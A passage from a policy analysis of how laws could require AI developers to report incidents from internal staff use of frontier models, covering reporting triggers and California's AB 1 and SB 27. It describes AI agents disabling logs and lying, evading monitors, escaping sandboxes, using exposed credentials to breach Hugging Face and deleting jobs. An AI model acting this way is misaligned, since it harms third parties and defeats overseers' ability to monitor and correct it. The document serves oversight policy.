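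Real events would not be independent. The Hugging Face breach involved hundreds of agents communicating with each other, so ten events might be a single episode. Monitoring would also change the result. If it stopped nine of the ten internal events and none of the external ones, the remaining internal event would have to be a thousand times as harmful as the average external one.

As the illustration shows, "riskiest" can refer to risk per session or to total harm. Staff use may have the higher risk per session and still cause less harm overall, because there is so much less of it.

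### What public release adds

Public release also gives the model to people who want to do harm. Staff use largely avoids this because a company knows its employees and can investigate them. An insider with a helpful-only model could still do great damage, but the public includes many more potential attackers, who can keep trying until a safeguard fails.

METR acknowledged in 2025 that testing before release can prevent outsiders from using a model for cybercrime or spreading knowledge of weapons of mass destruction, and is probably necessary. But it objected to treating an unreleased model as completely safe.

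Developers' decisions suggest they take the danger from outsiders seriously. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale because its ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws could have accelerated attacks on major operating systems and browsers, as Maheshwari and colleagues explain. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking capabilities to a small group of testers. Both companies had already let their own staff use these models.

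Astra's results show why the number of users matters. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol. The remaining 8.5% would still be a lot of successful attempts if thousands of people were trying. OpenAI has further safeguards to catch them, and needs those safeguards far more for its customers than for its staff.

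The comparison therefore comes out differently for different harms:

| Harm | Where is the risk greater? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of safety research or of a successor's training | Staff use | Customers' agents normally cannot reach the developer's training systems |
| An agent disabling the developer's monitoring or copying out weights | Staff use | Internal agents may have access to both |
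| A few insiders gaining excessive power | Staff use, especially of a model withheld from sale | Outsiders lack the same capabilities and may not know they exist |
| Theft of weights by outsiders | Similar likelihood; possibly worse consequences for an unreleased model | Thieves can take weights whether or not anyone is using them |
| Accidents in customers' systems | Public release | Customers run many more sessions on their own systems |
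| Deliberate misuse for cyberattacks or weapons | Public release | More users, including anonymous and determined attackers |
| Harmful advice to vulnerable users | Public release | The public includes children and people in crisis |

Calling staff use the riskiest deployment is defensible for the first two harms. For these, there is evidence from 2026 of access, of models helping to train other models and of agents evading monitors, though not of a sabotaged successor. The case is still largely theoretical for the concentration of power, and the claim is wrong for misuse by outsiders and harm to ordinary users.

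The claim that staff use is the riskiest deployment is strongest for harms that may injure nobody at first, such as a corrupted training run. A law that requires a report only after a death or damage to a power grid would miss the corrupted run until its effects reached the public, perhaps through a different model from the one that caused them.

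## What reporting rule could cover staff use?

A workable rule would require developers to report certain events at every stage of a model's life, including events that have harmed no one, and to report regularly on how staff use the model. No law in force goes that far, but several proposals from 2026 come closer, including a bill that reached the California legislature on 7 December.

### Three gaps in existing rules

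Kwon and Casper compared SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the EU AI Act (together with its code of practice), and the federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three gaps that each appear to some degree in all four.

One problem is unclear scope. SB 53 and the RAISE Act address internal use more directly than the other two. Both call for a large developer to review its risk assessments when it decides to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines that word. It could refer to the number of users, the length of time or how far the company relies on the results. A developer could let fifty engineers work with a model for a month and still claim that extensive use had not begun.

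Another gap is that compliance checks are designed for a fixed model. Some rules call for a check at set dates, so the regulator only occasionally sees the state of a model that changes daily. Others call for a check when the model has changed materially, which leaves the developer to decide what is material. The EU code lists access to additional tools as an example of a material change, but a developer could add twenty tools one at a time and judge each addition too small to count.

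The last gap is that regulators lack information, a problem Kwon and Casper describe as circular. A regulator usually has to establish that a company or model falls under the law before it can demand details, but it needs those details to establish this. The federal bill would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and model weights, but only from developers it knows about. A company could run a powerful internal model for years in breach of the bill without anyone outside noticing. New York's register will list developers but not their internal models. In the EU, a developer must submit a detailed report on a model when it places the model on the market, so the AI Office mainly sees the company's high-level safety framework if the model is purely internal.

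Redefining "deploy" to include staff use would clarify the scope, but it would give a regulator authority over models it did not know existed.

### Five possible triggers

Release is the easiest trigger to verify, since a company can hardly sell a model in secret. A reporting duty that starts at release also adds little work, because the developer is already preparing documents for the launch. However, it covers accidents among customers but nothing that happens before release, and a developer can avoid it by keeping the model in-house.

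The US federal framework of June 2026 bases the timing of government access on a model's release date. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. If this had applied to Mythos Preview, and the April launch to partners had counted as release, officials could have seen the model from 8 March, 12 days after staff began using it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before release, so officials would have waited about five months to see it. Officials can use early access to test a model, but not to learn what it has already done to its developer's systems.

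A rule triggered by **first internal use** would cover the weeks when only staff have a model. The regulator would also learn that the model exists, which is the information Kwon and Casper find missing. First use may be hard to date, because a model may pass gradually from experiments to work the company relies on, and staff may pick up new snapshots every few days. A law could instead define first use by permissions, for example the first time an agent running on the model can change live code or read company credentials. The company's access records would show the date. Such a rule would still miss accidents during training and during tests that come before any staff use. Requiring an assessment first would delay staff access. A company could also avoid the rule by calling the early weeks an evaluation.

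**A capability threshold** would base reporting on how dangerous a model is, regardless of its commercial use. Kwon and Casper suggest as triggers evidence of sophisticated deception, of acting autonomously beyond set limits, or of advanced ability in biology or chemistry. This rule would cover a dangerous in-house model before anything had gone wrong, but it would miss the theft of a model just below the threshold and any model that nobody had tested properly. Somebody would also have to run the tests and revise the thresholds as models improve. Developers could avoid reporting by testing late or by training a model to score below the threshold.

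**A listed event** triggers the duty to report at any stage of the model's life. This rule covers only the events the legislature listed, so it misses new kinds of failure and the ordinary operations that led up to a failure. The company has to sort through the sessions its monitors flag to find the few that qualify, and the amount of work depends on the list. A developer can avoid reporting by not looking for these events or by reading a definition narrowly, and SB 53's deception clause is easy to read narrowly.

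**A calendar rule** requires reports at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Periodic reports can reveal slow changes, such as agents gaining more permissions or setting off more alerts, and a developer cannot avoid them by arguing that an event falls outside a definition. Arnold and Llerena also cite METR's argument that regular reports remove the incentive to rush an assessment before a launch. The disadvantage is delay. If incidents are spread evenly over a 90-day quarter, the average one is 45 days old when the quarter ends, before anyone has drafted the report. The six weeks in which only Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview could fit between two quarterly reports. A developer can also comply by submitting a general summary that contains almost no information.

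These triggers give different results in the four test cases. Under the table's assumptions, release, first internal use and a capability threshold each start a continuing duty to report incidents, including near misses, and contained tests designed to provoke misconduct are exempt from everything except periodic reports.

| Trigger | Case 1: staff's agent disables a log and lies | Case 2: same conduct in a test built to provoke it | Case 3: model enters another company's server during a test | Case 4: intruder copies the weights |
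|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | No | No | No | No |
| First internal use | Yes | No, exempt | Only if staff already use the model | Yes |
| Capability threshold | Only if the developer has found that the model crosses it | No, exempt | Only if the developer has found that the model crosses it | Only if the developer has found that the model crosses it |
| Listed event | Yes, if the list includes evading monitoring | No, exempt | Yes, if the list includes unauthorised access | Yes, if the list includes theft without injury |
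| Calendar | Yes, but perhaps months late | Yes, as a test result | Yes, but perhaps months late | Yes, but probably too late for a warning |

A rule that lists reportable events works best for the three cases that call for a prompt report. Scheduled reports suit Case 2, where a regulator may want to know the result but has no emergency to deal with. First internal use is a good trigger for a short notice that a model exists, which a regulator could then follow up, but not for incident reports. Combining the three need not add much work, since the notice could be a few lines long and large developers in California already owe the state regular summaries.

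### Proposals to widen incident reporting

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had once fought the law. Naming training and evaluation in the law would make clear that it covers unreleased models. But under the state's reading, this would not make a similar breach reportable unless the legislature also changed the definition of a critical safety incident.

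Arnold and Llerena would change the definition so that developers report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed. More generally, they would base reporting on whether an event is likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks. They suggest including events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security. Deception would require a report, but so could events that don't involve it.

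This approach handles the test cases well. Case 1 exposes a monitoring failure, Case 3 is unexpected, and Case 4 is a security failure. The approach doesn't require proof of what the model was trying to do. But "unexpected" is open to dispute, since a developer that had predicted its agents would disable logs could say it was not surprised when they did. Arnold and Llerena would give an agency limited power to refine the rules. The agency could use that power to settle such disputes and to stop requiring reports of events that have become well understood.

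They would pair the wider scope with lighter reports, because a short form takes little effort to complete. They reserve the narrow categories in today's laws for more demanding disclosures. An agency would need power to investigate serious events, since it often cannot know in advance what to ask. A short form would leave out much of what they ask about the Hugging Face breach, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, how the company detected the breach, whether it had seen similar incidents before, and what safeguards it would add before using the models again.

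Two reports published in November address the same problem. In *Trust but Verify*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) treat SB 53 as a first step that lets developers design their own safety practices while the state checks their claims. They conclude that California will need both to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also warn that responding too early could entrench ineffective policies. The report's summary sets a goal for incident reporting without specifying what should trigger a report, but it lists the triage of incident information among the decisions California must make early. Some of the report's contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome, including Anthropic, OpenAI and California's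 Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

California's Government Operations Agency published the other report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. It influenced two bills that legislators introduced on 7 December, AB 1 and SB 27. In *RTFB*, his review of both bills, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that they carry out the agency's recommendations and in some places go further.

### AB 1: assessment before staff use

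Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, introduced AB 1 to strengthen SB 53. According to her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), it is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including the Hugging Face breach, met SB 53's reporting threshold. The bill would expand the definition of critical safety incidents to cover the summer's loss-of-control incidents. The table compares the bill's main provisions with current law, using the computing threshold that Mowshowitz gives.

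| | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline for an incident report | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline when lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | One hour |
| Computing power that makes a model "frontier" | More than 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| What makes a developer "large" | Revenue above $500 million a year | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
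| Risk assessment before internal use | Large developers describe and follow their own process | Developers must assess frontier models for catastrophic risk |
| Outside checks | None required | State-assigned evaluators inside large developers |
| Emergency orders by Cal OES | None | To contain an incident or disclose information about one |

AB 1's new test for a large developer matters for staff use because it would apply SB 53's stricter duties to a company that spends heavily on research, even if the company sold nothing and kept every model to itself. Without AB 1, those duties might not apply to such a company because it may have little revenue. The lower computing threshold matches the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

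AB 1 would use both first internal use and listed events as triggers. An assessment before staff use gives the developer a reason to find problems early, but it cannot replace incident reports. A check longer than the 24 hours Anthropic gave Mythos Preview might find more problems, but some will probably still appear only in use.

Case 3 should be reportable under AB 1, because several of the summer's incidents were intrusions into other companies' systems during tests. Case 1 is less certain, since an agent that disables one log has not necessarily escaped its developer's control. Mowshowitz reports that the bill adds recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, as a catastrophic risk. If the bill keeps SB 53's condition that deception must demonstrate increased catastrophic risk, the addition would make that condition easier to meet when an agent hides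 what it has done to training code. Case 4 is also uncertain, because the bill will cover loss of control, according to Bauer-Kahan's summary, but a human thief copying weights is a different kind of event.

Mowshowitz strongly endorses AB 1 but expects its authors to fix technical problems. Encode AI, the Secure AI Project and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sponsor it. The Speaker of the Assembly, Robert Rivas, is a co-author. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supports both bills based on what he has heard about them. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called them urgent and hoped that Google would support them. Wolfe and Nanda were giving their own opinions, and their companies may take a different position.

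### SB 27: a delay before AI research

State senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would regulate the most sensitive kind of staff use. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would make companies wait before using new models internally to train others and would cap the share of computing power they could devote to recursive self-improvement. Cal OES would review and adjust both limits every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories but did not name them.

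Accounts of the delay differ. Focal News describes a wait before new models can train other models, while Mowshowitz describes one before they can be used for AI research and development, which is much broader. An agent that fixes a bug in a research tool is doing research and development but probably isn't training another model. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* describes the delay as one Cal OES may choose to impose after making regulatory findings and considering less burdensome options. If so, a new model might already be doing research by the time the agency acted.

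Delaying a model's use in research could make incident reports more useful if staff could still use the model for other work in the meantime. They might find faults that tests miss before the model could affect its successor. If the delay covered all staff use, the company would learn much less during that time. However, a delay limited to research would give developers an incentive to describe research as ordinary engineering, so the rule would need as much attention to permissions as one triggered by first use.

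SB 27 also requires monthly reports on a company's models and how it divides computing power between safety work and advancing capabilities. Independent evaluators would verify these reports, according to White in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. A regulator could learn from them that the company had started running far more research on its newest model, but would need a separate incident report to learn that an agent had sabotaged some of that research.

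Supporters argue that competition prevents companies from slowing down on their own. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke at the bill's launch, said companies know basic safety practices that would reduce the danger but lack the time to carry them out. Becker said the race between companies was outpacing safety checks. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* describes the bill's purpose as slowing AI's advance and managing its risks better.

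The caps are more controversial than the reports. The commentator Roon thinks AB 1 seems good but has mixed feelings about SB 27, because it might limit the fraction of computing power a laboratory can use for self-improvement. One problem with such a limit is that it lets larger companies do more. Under a 20% cap, a laboratory with a million chips could use 200,000 for self-improvement, while one with 100,000 could use only 20,000. Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 too, but says that a year ago he would have feared poor or overly aggressive implementation. He now thinks the danger is urgent enough to take that risk.

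That argument might justify limits on research, but it is not needed to justify incident reports. A legislator who thinks SB 27 goes too far could still vote for AB 1. Both bills are at an early stage and could change considerably, since the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027.

### Near misses and deadlines

A duty to report near misses has to cover Case 1 without producing more reports than an agency can read. One way to do this is to list the ways a model or intruder could get past protections that would trigger a report, which could include disabling monitoring, leaving a sandbox, using credentials without permission, copying weights and entering an outsider's system. An agent that only took a forbidden shortcut in a coding task would not qualify. Staff could usually tell from access records whether an incident was on the list, without deciding whether the agent meant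 to deceive anyone.

The reporting deadline also matters, as OpenAI's experience shows. Suppose the law had required the company to report the alert of 27 June 2026, when agents were scanning its research network, with the deadline counted from that day. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, while the agents were attacking Hugging Face. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June, and AB 1's 24-hour deadline on 28 June.

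An early report would have helped only if someone at the agency had understood it and acted. An official reading a two-sentence notice would have known less than OpenAI's own responders, who let the run continue. Still, a second opinion from someone with no stake in finishing the run might have helped.

AB 1 conflicts here with Arnold and Llerena, who would allow more time to report even events like the Hugging Face breach. The June scan is a good argument for AB 1's shorter deadline, if the first report can be brief. A developer can say within a day that agents have left their sandbox and whether it has stopped them, but it may need weeks to explain why they left. The one-hour deadline is harder to meet, but it applies only when lives are at imminent risk, and in those cases a false alarm does much less harm than a late warning.

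### Tests, and the duty to look

An exception for evaluations should protect researchers who provoke bad behaviour on purpose, but accidents during their tests should still be reported. The exception should therefore cover only the behaviour a test was designed to provoke, and only while the effects stay inside the test environment. It would cover Mythos Preview's breakout from a secured computer, which the test called for, but not the model's posts on public websites. Arnold and Llerena's interest in unexpected events leads to the same result, because researchers expect the behaviour they design a test to provoke.

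A rule that requires developers to report incidents must also require them to monitor for incidents, or the developer with the worst monitoring will appear to have the fewest. Kwon and Casper suggest that companies keep auditable records of changes to their systems, evaluations and incidents. For agents with access to weights, training code or monitoring tools, a law could require a log that the agent cannot alter and set a minimum period for keeping it. Anthropic has no record to confirm what its job-deleting agent intended, so it could have filed only a partial report even if it had been willing to file a full one.

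Risk assessments need a minimum standard for the same reason. AB 1's requirement to assess a model before internal use will accomplish little if a company can satisfy it by answering a few easy questions. Kwon and Casper suggest that the state set criteria for an adequate assessment and ask for the underlying data and methods, not just a summary.

Evaluators inside the company could check both the logs and the assessments. According to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026), AB 1 would station independent safety auditors at the companies that build the most advanced models. Kwon and Casper point to a precedent in nuclear power, where federal inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data. METR and other groups already work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but on terms they agreed with the companies. Under AB 1 the state would assign the evaluators,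 so a developer could not choose a more agreeable one.

Nobody yet knows how well this would work at scale. California has experience with the general idea. Its governor had signed bills relating to independent audits by mid-September, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). But News From The States (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that lawmakers are still learning what AI evaluators do and where relying on them can go wrong. Becker said the cost of independent evaluation under SB 27 was still being worked out.

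Employees are another check, and Kwon and Casper think they may be the only reliable source when a company conceals a violation. SB 53 protects some of them, but legislators removed contractors from its whistleblower protections in 2025, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. A contractor who tests unreleased models may see the same events as an employee but have less protection for reporting them. AB 1 would strengthen whistleblower protections, and including contractors would be sensible.

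### Who receives the reports, and what they can do

Arnold and Llerena object to state laws that restrict the sharing of internal-use assessments, which may contain the most important information about national security. They expect the federal government to lead on such matters because states often lack the expertise, resources and political legitimacy. They also note that the EU AI Act allows European authorities to exchange confidential information with other countries that have signed confidentiality agreements.

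Incident reports can be useful even when they are shared narrowly. If OpenAI had noticed and reported in May 2026 that its agents were using exposed Hugging Face credentials, an agency could have warned Hugging Face without naming OpenAI or publishing anything. Arnold and Llerena also suggest that companies could anonymise and combine some reports, so that nobody is punished for discovering a problem. That would suit frequent, minor events, but for a serious one the agency needs to know which company to contact.

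The agency that receives reports also needs the power to act on them. Cal OES currently receives reports under SB 53 but cannot order a developer to stop a run. AB 1 would let it issue emergency orders to contain an incident, and a section of the bill concerns a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center, according to Mowshowitz. An agency that can halt work inside a company must be able to tell a dangerous event from a false alarm, so it needs technical staff as much as legal powers.

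Penalties are a separate problem for models that never leave the company. Kwon and Casper suggest that a regulator could block external release until a developer complies with the rules on internal use. That would put pressure on a company planning a launch, but not on one that intends to keep its model internal. Their other suggestions, fines scaled to revenue and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems, do not depend on release.

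Congress could also take the decision away from the states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports on a draft by representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. A safety group criticised the draft for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. If Congress overrode SB 53 and similar state laws without creating a federal duty to report incidents, developers would owe American authorities fewer reports on staff use than they do now. Bonta said he was "not holding my breath" for Congress and wants California to act first.
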